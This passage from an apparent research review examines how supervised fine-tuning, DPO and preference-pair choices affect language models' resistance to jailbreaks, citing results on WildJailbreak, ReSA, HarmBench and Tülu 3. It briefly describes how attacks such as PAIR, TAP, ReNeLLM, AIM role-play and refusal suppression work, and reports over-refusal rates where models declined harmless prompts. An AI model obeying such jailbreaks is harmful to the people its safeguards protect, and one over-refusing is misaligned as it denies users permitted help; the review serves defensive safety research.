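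Jiang and colleagues made training prompts by having a language model rewrite plain harmful requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. They filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful, and they rewrote harmless requests in the same style. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 examples, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and rewritten form. The training mixture for the open Tülu 3 models later included part of it.

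| Kind of prompt | Examples | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain harmless, but resembling a harmful request | 50,050 | A helpful answer by GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | The refusal already written for the plain version |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | A helpful answer by GPT-3.5 |

The adversarial harmful prompts are paired with refusals reused from the plain harmful prompts, so an experimenter can swap one kind of prompt for the other while changing almost nothing else.

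### Plain requests, adversarial requests or both

Jiang and colleagues did this with SFT alone. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions, with all refusals removed, and added different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version used 50,000 examples of each kind. In the table, "DAN" stands for "Do Anything Now", a collection of jailbreak templates from another source. One over-refusal column uses harmless prompts from XSTest, and the other uses 250 held-out adversarial harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

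| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
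| Both, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Replacing plain prompts with adversarial ones in the supervised fine-tuning data cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 57.5% to 2.5%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to refuse jailbreaks without a preference objective. But the same rewriting process produced the training and test prompts, so the result shows this only for the kinds of jailbreak covered in training.

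DAN is a better test of generalisation because it is an attack from outside the training data. Training on adversarial prompts also gave a much lower ASR here than training on plain ones (16.0% against 43.7%), but only when the training data included harmless prompts in the same style. The model trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone had an ASR of 1.0% on WildJailbreak but 44.3% on DAN, no better than the model trained on plain prompts. It also refused more than half of the adversarial harmless prompts.

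A plausible explanation is that this model learned to refuse a style of writing. Every prompt it had seen in the WildJailbreak style was harmful, so the style alone was enough to predict a refusal, but DAN prompts are written differently. Adding harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak style forces the model to rely on what the user is asking for. Jiang and colleagues recommend the harmless examples mainly to avoid over-refusal. They didn't test this explanation for the DAN results, but if it is right, the harmless half of a safety dataset also contributes to robustness.

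A fifth of plain requests still succeeded against the model trained on adversarial prompts. The model trained on all four kinds did well on every measure, though it also had more safety examples than the others. Its ASR on plain requests was 3.1%, against 1.9% for the model trained on plain prompts, a difference of two requests out of 159. On JailbreakTrigger, a set of simple jailbreak templates, plain and adversarial data worked equally well, with refusal rates of 79.8% and 80.0%. Training on both gave a refusal rate of 86.8%.

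Jiang and colleagues trained one baseline on DAN prompts and two public preference datasets, using the preferred responses as SFT targets. Its ASR on DAN was 27.3%, well below the 66.0% of the model without safety data, but its ASR was only slightly lower than that model's on WildJailbreak (67.7%) and was higher on plain requests (66.0%). Jiang and colleagues suspect that the preferred responses made poor targets, since a response can win a comparison just by being less bad than the other. If they are right, comparing SFT and DPO on the same preference dataset may put SFT at a disadvantage, because SFT needs the chosen response to be good, while DPO needs it only to be better than the rejected one.

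### Attack types left out of training

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed whole types of attack from the training data. Their method teaches a model to summarise the answer it would give and check that summary against a safety policy before answering or refusing. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise a request more easily than it can disguise the answer. Their dataset, ReSA, has 80,426 examples. Most of the prompts come from WildJailbreak, and about 17,000 come from three automated attacks: PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt; PAP, which uses persuasion; and GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates.

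The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with the safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge. The WildJailbreak model is an SFT baseline that Cao and colleagues trained on all 262,000 examples in the WildJailbreak dataset.

| Attack | In ReSA's training data? | Original model | SFT on WildJailbreak | SFT on ReSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 73.8% | 67.1% | 30.4% |
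| PAP | Yes | 35.1% | 24.0% | 3.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 86.3% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| TAP | No | 57.5% | 39.6% | 15.0% |
| ReNeLLM | No | 33.9% | 32.3% | 11.8% |
| DeepInception | No | 47.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The last two columns differ in their responses as well as their prompts, because only the ReSA model learned to check its answer before giving it. To separate these effects, Cao and colleagues trained another version on the 63,000 ReSA examples that did not come from PAIR, PAP or GPTFuzzer. It resisted several attacks better than the WildJailbreak baseline with a quarter as many examples, so the content of the responses made a difference. The full ReSA model resisted TAP and ReNeLLM better than the reduced version, although neither attack appeared in either model's training data. Training on more types of attack therefore seems to help a model resist types it has not seen.

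Those attacks may not have been entirely new. TAP is closely related to PAIR but searches over a tree of revised prompts instead of a single sequence, so training on PAIR may have covered part of it. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, is a more convincing example of a new attack. The full model also had 17,000 more training examples, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the result, since Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples made another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about as robust as the full dataset did.

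Results for GPTFuzzer and PAIR show that whether an attack appears in the training data is a poor guide to how well a model resists it. WildJailbreak has no GPTFuzzer prompts, yet training on it cut GPTFuzzer's ASR from 86.3% to 5.8%, presumably because users' own jailbreaks often follow similar templates. ReSA does include PAIR prompts, and PAIR was still the most successful attack on the ReSA model. PAIR adapts its prompts to the model it attacks. Cao and colleagues generated the training prompts by attacking the original model, but in testing PAIR adapted to the weaknesses that remained after training.

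More prompts may not have been necessary to fix those weaknesses. When Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same ReSA prompts, PAIR's ASR fell to 3.2%. The average over plain requests and seven attack settings fell from 9.5% with SFT to 0.7%. Llama Guard supplied part of the reward and also judged the results, but a separate classifier showed a similar improvement, from 4.2% to 0.4%. Even with the same prompts, this substantial gain can't be attributed to the objective alone, because reinforcement learning trained on the model's own responses, eight per prompt, and made ten passes through the data instead of two.

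None of these gains came from indiscriminate refusal. Averaged over three tests, over-refusal was 6.7% for the original model, 7.7% after SFT on WildJailbreak, 5.0% after SFT on ReSA and 3.2% after reinforcement learning.

### Training older models on the benchmark

A recent model may do well on a public benchmark because it trained on that benchmark. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much this matters. They fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, then ran 13 attacks on these models and on two newer ones, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They repeated the test with a new set of harmful requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench.

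| Average ASR over 13 attacks | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, original | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Older models, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 27.9% on HarmBench and 26.1% on the new requests, and that the newer models' ASR was 40.2% and 36.0% lower than that of the original older models. The averages in the table show that these are percentage points. In relative terms, fine-tuning cut successful attacks by a little under half, and the newer models had 60% to 70% fewer than the original older ones.

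Since a gap remained after fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues infer that the newer models' robustness comes primarily from better data curation, multi-stage alignment and red teaming. "Primarily" is hard to defend, because fine-tuning on a single benchmark closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench and 73% on the new requests. The similar improvement on new requests suggests that the older models did not just memorise the benchmark but learned to refuse more generally. If so, the experiment was closer to a small amount of safety training than to a simulation of leakage.

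The remaining 10 to 12 points could have many causes. The newer models were commercial systems that differed from the older ones in capability, surrounding safeguards and training. Of the causes Xu and colleagues propose, curation and red teaming change the data, while "alignment" can involve both the data and the objective. So even if they are right, their explanation does not favour preference optimisation.

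The choice of newer models also widened the gap. In the survey's main test, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B had average attack success rates of about 62%, no better than Mistral-7B, while o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust of the ten models. Qwen2.5-7B came out several months after HarmBench, so even its original version may have had some exposure to it.

The results also appear to contain an error. All 13 figures for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong. The effects are smaller in the other two columns, where Qwen's average on HarmBench fell from 56.4% to 36.0% and Mistral's on the new requests fell from 55.2% to 37.1%. In both cases, fine-tuning closed about 56% of the gap to the newer models.

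The new requests test whether refusals generalise to other harmful subjects, but not whether they generalise to new attacks, because Xu and colleagues used the same 13 methods on both sets. Xu and colleagues also don't specify whether the fine-tuning prompts were plain requests or jailbreaks, what the target responses were, or which objective they used. If the prompts were plain, every attack was new to the models, and fine-tuning helped much more against some attacks than others. For Qwen on HarmBench, GPTFuzzer's success rate dropped from 87.5% to 6.0% and PAIR's barely changed (51% to 50%), while the rate for CipherChat, which encodes requests, rose from 14% to 38%. Xu and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for the fine-tuned models, so some of the average improvement may come from refusing too much.

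### DPO without safety data, and attacks without DPO

Zephyr 7B is an opposite case, because it had preference optimisation but no training to refuse. Its developers applied SFT and then DPO to the pretrained Mistral 7B, with preference pairs aimed at helpfulness. In *HarmBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared Zephyr with R2D2, which they had trained against attacks that changed throughout training.

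R2D2 uses GCG, the automated suffix attack. Generating one GCG prompt from scratch took about 20 minutes, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. At each of 500 training steps they drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and then updated the model. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. For an attack prompt $x$, a harmful opening $t$ that the attack is trying to obtain and a fixed refusal $r$, the model minimises

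$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(t\mid x)\big) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(r\mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term pushes the model away from the harmful opening, the second pulls it towards the refusal, and the third preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The table compares attack success rates on HarmBench's test requests. It includes Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained on attacks written by people.

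| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 67.8% | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| PAP | 32.4% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9.1% |

Zephyr complied with two thirds of plain harmful requests, and GCG raised that rate by less than 2 percentage points. The model had hardly any refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to overcome. DPO on helpfulness pairs evidently does not make a model safe as a side effect. Bai and colleagues found much the same for RLHF on helpfulness comparisons.

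RLHF may not make a model resist jailbreaks even when its reward model is meant to capture harmlessness. Starling 7B was trained from OpenChat 3.5 using RLHF, with a reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the same test, it complied with 57.5% of plain requests, against 45.9% for a later release of OpenChat 3.5, and GCG attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time on both models. Starling was not trained from that later release, so this is not an exact before-and-after comparison, but it gives no sign that RLHF helped.

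The difference between Zephyr and R2D2 is weaker evidence about the effect of adversarial prompts than it looks. Both started from the pretrained Mistral 7B, and R2D2 used Zephyr's code for its SFT term, but Mazeika and colleagues changed more than the prompts. R2D2 had no DPO stage, and it was trained to refuse, which Zephyr was not. R2D2's loss also contrasts a refusal with a harmful opening, so its training is a form of preference optimisation too by the definition used here. Comparing R2D2 with a model trained with the same loss on plain requests would have shown how much the attacks contributed.

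Comparing attacks on the same model avoids most of these problems. GCG, the attack used to train R2D2, almost never succeeded against it, but TAP still succeeded 61.9% of the time, only 6 percentage points less than against Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack. R2D2 also resisted AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks fairly well, so its training generalised to some extent.

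Oddly, R2D2 complied with fewer harmful requests when they had a GCG suffix (6.3%) than when they didn't (15.0%). It may have learned to treat the suffix as a reason to refuse, as the model trained only on harmful WildJailbreak prompts seems to have done with their style. Without a suffix, R2D2 complied with 1% of HarmBench's short, self-contained requests but 48% of those that came with a passage of supporting text. Mazeika and colleagues tested its general usefulness with MT-Bench, where it scored 6.0 against 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, but they did not measure over-refusal.

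Llama 2 7B Chat has the opposite profile. GCG worked on it about five times as often as on R2D2, while TAP worked about a seventh as often. This is consistent with each model being strongest against attacks like those in its training data, since Meta's annotators wrote persuasive and role-play prompts in ordinary language, and GCG appends strings that are mostly gibberish. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways, but neither model's objective protected it equally well against both kinds of attack.

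## Changing the preference pairs while keeping DPO

Covering more attacks requires changing the prompts. Without changing the loss, researchers have also varied who writes the two responses DPO needs for each prompt, how sharply those responses differ and how many pairs the model sees. The outcomes range from models that resist two jailbreaks almost completely to models whose behaviour does not visibly change.

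### Who writes the responses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, held the prompts fixed and varied the source of the responses. They fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, with prompts from the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested the models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

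| Chosen response | Rejected response | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred response | The model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
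| The dataset's preferred response | The dataset's rejected response | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |

A reward model chose the responses labelled "best" and "worst" in the table. All six models had the lowest ASR when trained on pairs they had generated entirely themselves. The loss, the prompts and the number of pairs were the same throughout, so the responses account for the range of 42 percentage points in ASR. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with general prompts and tests of general ability, the source of the responses made almost no difference.

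Most of that range lies between the first three rows and the rest. In those three rows, the model's own response was also always labelled as rejected, whether or not it was harmful. Since the models had already been through safety SFT, some of those responses were presumably refusals, and DPO would then have trained the model away from refusing. Comparing the model's own responses with those from the pool of eleven models is a cleaner test of the source, because a reward model assigned the labels in both cases. The ASR is 14.3% with the model's own responses and 22.2% with the pool. It is lower with the model's own responses in all six models, although in three of them the difference is only two or three requests out of 100.

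Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that DPO learns superficial differences between the responses. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model wrote the rejected one, but it fell slowly when the model wrote both. A linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost without error. A model can reduce the loss on such pairs by moving towards GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes a response harmful, and DPO's gradient then fades before the model can learn much else. Across all the datasets, the ASR was lowest where the classifier found the pairs moderately hard to separate. It was somewhat higher where the classifier could barely separate them, possibly because the two responses hardly differed in safety.

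We still don't know what the superficial difference might be. Wang and colleagues started from an ASR of 51% and tried matching the average lengths of the two responses (49%), removing formatting artefacts (60%) and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt (53%), but none of this helped. The explanation fits the loss curves, but wrongly rejected refusals could produce the same high ASRs.

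The results here also depend heavily on the judge. On Llama-2-7B, GPT-4o put the ASR at 10% after training on the self-written pairs and 53% after training on the pairs with GPT-4o's responses. A judge that looked for stock refusal phrases put them at 66% and 64%. GPT-4o is more believable because, in one printed refusal, the self-trained model calls the request "not appropriate for this platform", which a phrase list could easily miss. Wang and colleagues call AdvBench a jailbreaking test but do not describe adding a jailbreak to its requests, so the figures seem to concern plain harmful requests. They also report no ASR for the SFT models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

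Some developers already build safety pairs from the model's own output, as in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several responses from the SFT model, scoring them for safety from 1 to 5 and pairing the highest with the lowest. The best response must score above 3, to avoid preferring a harmful answer just because the other is more harmful. Neither response may be more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

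### Fewer pairs with a clearer contrast

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, studied how many preference pairs DPO needs, and what kind. They trained three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) on 5,406 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They then attacked the models with two jailbreaks. AIM instructs the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

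Averaged over the three models, DPO cut the ASR from 41.1% to 2.7% under AIM and from 28.8% to 1.7% under refusal suppression. Over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%. The description of the data doesn't suggest that the pairs included either jailbreak, so the refusals appear to have generalised from other prompts. That result is better than the experiments on adversarial prompts would suggest, but all three models already had some safety training, and the attacks were not adapted to the new weights.

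Guan and colleagues' result does not favour preference optimisation over imitation, because they had no SFT baseline. SFT on the 5,406 safe responses might have done as well as DPO, or much worse. They instead compared DPO with activation steering, which alters a model's activations as it generates and leaves the weights unchanged. The best steering method, built from the same preference pairs, reached 30.8% under AIM and 19.8% under refusal suppression.

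The 5,406 pairs are a filtered subset of a training set of 63,094. In many of the remaining pairs, the two responses are presumably both safe or both unsafe, as they were in most of Meta's comparisons for Llama 2. Guan and colleagues varied the number of pairs from each source on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under refusal suppression, the ASR fell from 34.6% with 100 unfiltered pairs to 12.2% with 40,000. Training on 2,000 filtered pairs, a twentieth as many, gave a similar ASR of 12.8%. Larger sets also meant more training steps, which if anything favoured the 40,000 unfiltered pairs. Most of these figures come from a single run.

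The full sets compare as follows.

| Model | Pairs used for DPO | AIM ASR | Refusal suppression ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 83.3% | 34.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63,094 unfiltered | 18.5% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,406 filtered | 1.3% | 0.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 16.6% | 29.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63,094 unfiltered | 2.9% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
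| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,406 filtered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Filtering clearly improved Llama. The small Qwen model became very hard to jailbreak but also refused more than two thirds of harmless prompts, so part of its robustness is probably indiscriminate refusal. The small Qwen model also accounts for nearly all of the rise in average over-refusal, since Llama's rate fell slightly and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 3.2% to 5.2%.

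Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, select pairs by how much they add to one another. They represent each pair by the vector

$$z = a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)$$

where $a$ is the model's average final-layer activation over a response. Two pairs whose vectors point the same way should push the model in much the same direction, so the second is largely redundant. Their method favours pairs with large vectors that point in different directions. It picked 30,000 of 259,000 pairs from five datasets, or 11.6%, and DPO on those recovered most of the safety gain from the whole collection. Much of a large safety dataset, then, may be repetition.

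Guan and colleagues also trained on one kind of harm and tested on others. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B under refusal suppression, averaged over three runs.

| Test requests | ASR before DPO | After general pairs | After cybercrime pairs | After physical-harm pairs | After toxicity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Cybercrime | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
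| Physical harm | 40.0% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Toxicity | 13.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Refusals transferred widely. Pairs about physical harm protected the model against general requests almost as well as general pairs did. The cybercrime pairs were the worst at teaching the model to refuse cybercrime. On Qwen2.5-14B, they left the failure rate on cybercrime requests about the same (37.3% before, 38.3% after), while the physical-harm pairs lowered it to 28.4%. Part of the reason may be that there were only 787 cybercrime pairs, compared with 1,500 of each other kind. The category label may also be misleading, because a training pair counted as cybercrime only if it also carried a privacy-violation label, whereas the test requests came from a benchmark category for computer intrusion.

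### The same pairs in different models

The same preference pairs can have different effects on different models. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) found this by applying DPO to several models that had already been through safety SFT in Arabic. The pairs covered 10,000 harmful prompts, with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer, and 10,000 harmless prompts, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. The test set had 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts, none of them a jailbreak.

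| Model | Harmful prompts refused, SFT → DPO | Harmless prompts refused, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.4% | 18.6% → 13.8% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |

In two further runs, Qwen2.5-3B ended up refusing about 85% of harmful prompts. For Llama and both Qwen models, the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts moved together. DPO changed how readily these models refuse, but there was little sign that it made them better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. ALLaM refused somewhat fewer harmful prompts after DPO, with almost no benefit in return.

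Llama's result is surprising because it refused more harmless prompts after training, even though half of its pairs explicitly taught it not to refuse them. Zbib and colleagues also tried harmless pairs that ranked two helpful answers and contained no refusal. Llama then refused 94.5% of harmful prompts and 28.3% of harmless ones, which is not very different from its result with the original pairs. The starting model mattered more than this change to the pairs.

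The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO because Zbib and colleagues picked each SFT model as the best of several configurations but did no such search for DPO. The DPO figures also come from single runs, and at least one configuration was unstable. Two Llama runs differed nominally only in the order of examples in the training file, which the software reshuffled anyway. One model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%, so differences of three or four points are hard to interpret. A response without a refusal is also not always harmful. Annotators examined 44 responses to harmful prompts that contained no effective refusal and judged 25 to be harmful. The others were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused answers.

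### Why a good training margin can accompany bad behaviour

Developers often track DPO training by each pair's margin, which is the quantity $u$ in the earlier gradient (the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, multiplied by $\beta$), and by the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. Both are incomplete measures of success because they depend only on how far the probabilities of two fixed responses per prompt have moved relative to each other. The model's behaviour when a user sends a request depends on the probabilities of all the responses it could give.

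The margin can grow while the refusal becomes less likely, as the DPO gradient implies. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and investigate where the lost probability goes. Their simplest experiments used a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The training update follows the difference between the two words' internal vectors, and when the words have similar meanings, that difference can point away from the meaning they share.

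The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs in which both responses were often similar refusals. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they scored the similarity of the two responses by

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} a_{w,k},\ \sum_{k} a_{l,k} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_{k} a_{w,k} \Big\rVert^2$$

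where $a_{w,k}$ and $a_{l,k}$ are the model's final activations just before the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The angle brackets denote an inner product. This has the same form as the earlier condition for a chosen response to lose probability, with activations in place of gradients. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the damage, and did so more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. In this case a change to the data beat a change to the objective.

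It also complicates the advice to use a model's own responses, because two samples from one model may well be similar refusals. Wang and colleagues got their best results from pairs of moderate contrast. That is roughly what we would expect if very similar pairs can displace refusals and very different pairs mostly teach style.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a different kind of failure. The developers of Manacá-1B, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, used DPO three times to try to make it refuse harmful requests. Two attempts used pairs from outside sources, about 28,400 in one case. The other used pairs built from the model's own output, with a good refusal preferred to the harmful answer the model had given. That run ended with an accuracy of almost 100% and an average margin of 1.03, but the model then refused none of 16 new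 harmful requests.

Likelihood displacement cannot explain this, because the refusals became more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logged values mean that the log-probability of the chosen refusals rose by about 8.5 on average, which makes them nearly 5,000 times as likely. The log-probability of the harmful answers fell by about 1.8, which cuts their probability to roughly a sixth. If a particular refusal started with a probability of one in ten million, it would now have a probability of one in 2,000. The model would still comply almost every time, perhaps in slightly different words from the answer it had learned to avoid.

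Menezes and colleagues point to the first token. The margin uses the probability of each refusal token given the earlier ones, but in ordinary use the model has to start the refusal itself. If the chance of opening with a refusal rises from 0.1% to 1%, that contributes 2.3 to the gain in log-probability, and better predictions of the later tokens can supply the rest. But a model that always picks its most likely first token would behave exactly as before.

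They describe this margin as perfect, but a margin has no maximum. At 1.03 the DPO loss is still about 0.31, slightly less than half its starting value, so the run may have stopped too early or changed the weights too little. Guan and colleagues, who also trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, used a learning rate fifty times higher. The batch sizes and starting models differed, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the Manacá result is only weak evidence that DPO could not have worked there.

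SFT did make the model refuse harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned the second-generation model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to requests that it might wrongly refuse, and 1,700 general examples. Refusals of 218 new harmful requests rose from 1–3% to 97.2%, and a manual check found only one unsafe response. The model also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. The balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones depended heavily on the data mixture. As general examples rose from 10% to 50% of the data, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 16 out of 16 to 14.

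These runs don't compare the objectives fairly, since the SFT run used different prompts and many helpful examples, and started from a different model than the self-generated DPO run. Menezes and colleagues also tested refusals of held-out requests rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Still, a model with a margin of 1.03 had refused no requests, and they discovered this only by letting it write its own answers.

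## Open training pipelines measured stage by stage

Most developers publish only a finished model, so outsiders can't tell at which stage it learned to refuse. A few also publish the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from the end of each stage. Anyone can then run the same test on an SFT model and on the DPO model trained from it. The two models share the same pretraining and SFT, but DPO changes both the data and the loss.

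### The Tülu 3 and OLMo recipes

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published two families of models in this way. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, in three stages. The table gives the data for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | Training data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with responses | 110,983 prompts from three safety datasets |
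| DPO | 271,409 preference pairs | No separate safety set, but 116,355 pairs reuse SFT prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 prompts with checkable answers | None |

Safety data therefore enters mainly at SFT, where it makes up about 12% of the prompts. WildJailbreak, the set of rewritten requests described earlier, supplies 50,000 of these safety prompts. Another 50,000 come from WildGuardMix, which also mixes plain and adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless. The rest come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline for reasons such as a missing detail or an ability it lacks. The model has thus trained on jailbreaks before preference optimisation begins.

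To build the pairs, Lambert and colleagues had four models answer each prompt, sometimes including their own SFT model. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring response became the rejected one. GPT-4o may still have rated a sensible refusal well, but an answer that followed the instruction could easily have scored higher, in which case DPO would train the model away from refusing.

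The loss could amplify such a mistake. Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

Training used $\beta = 5$, and each token's weight is $\beta$ divided by the length of its response. If the ratings rank a harmful answer of 400 tokens above a refusal of 20, each refusal token has a weight of 0.25 and each answer token a weight of 0.0125. The loss therefore pushes each refusal token down 20 times as hard as it pushes each answer token up. When the ratings rank the refusal first, the loss pushes its tokens up with the same larger weight, so the outcome depends on how often the ratings put refusals first.

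The last stage replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. The program gives a fixed reward of 10 for a correct answer to a maths problem, or for a response that meets a stated constraint such as a word count, and zero for anything else. Nothing in this stage concerns safety, so any change in safety is a side effect.

The institute also pretrained the OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released the full training data, code and logs for OLMo 2, with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's later training follows the Tülu 3 recipe, with sources limited to permissive licences. OLMo 3 has a larger SFT set. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the OLMo 3 recipe, reports about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, including 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs from CoCoNot. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026)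 removed the SFT examples derived from WildGuardMix before running its own safety training. The institute used one pretrained OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters to train an Instruct branch for conversation and a Think branch that writes out its reasoning. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a third branch, RL-Zero, which goes straight to reinforcement learning without SFT.

### Tülu 3 was safest after SFT

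Lambert and colleagues measure safety as the average score on six benchmarks, where higher is better. Two of the six also give credit for answering harmless prompts.

| Safety score | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

All three models scored highest after SFT, and their scores fell with DPO. The final 8B model still scored well above the 75.2 scored by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

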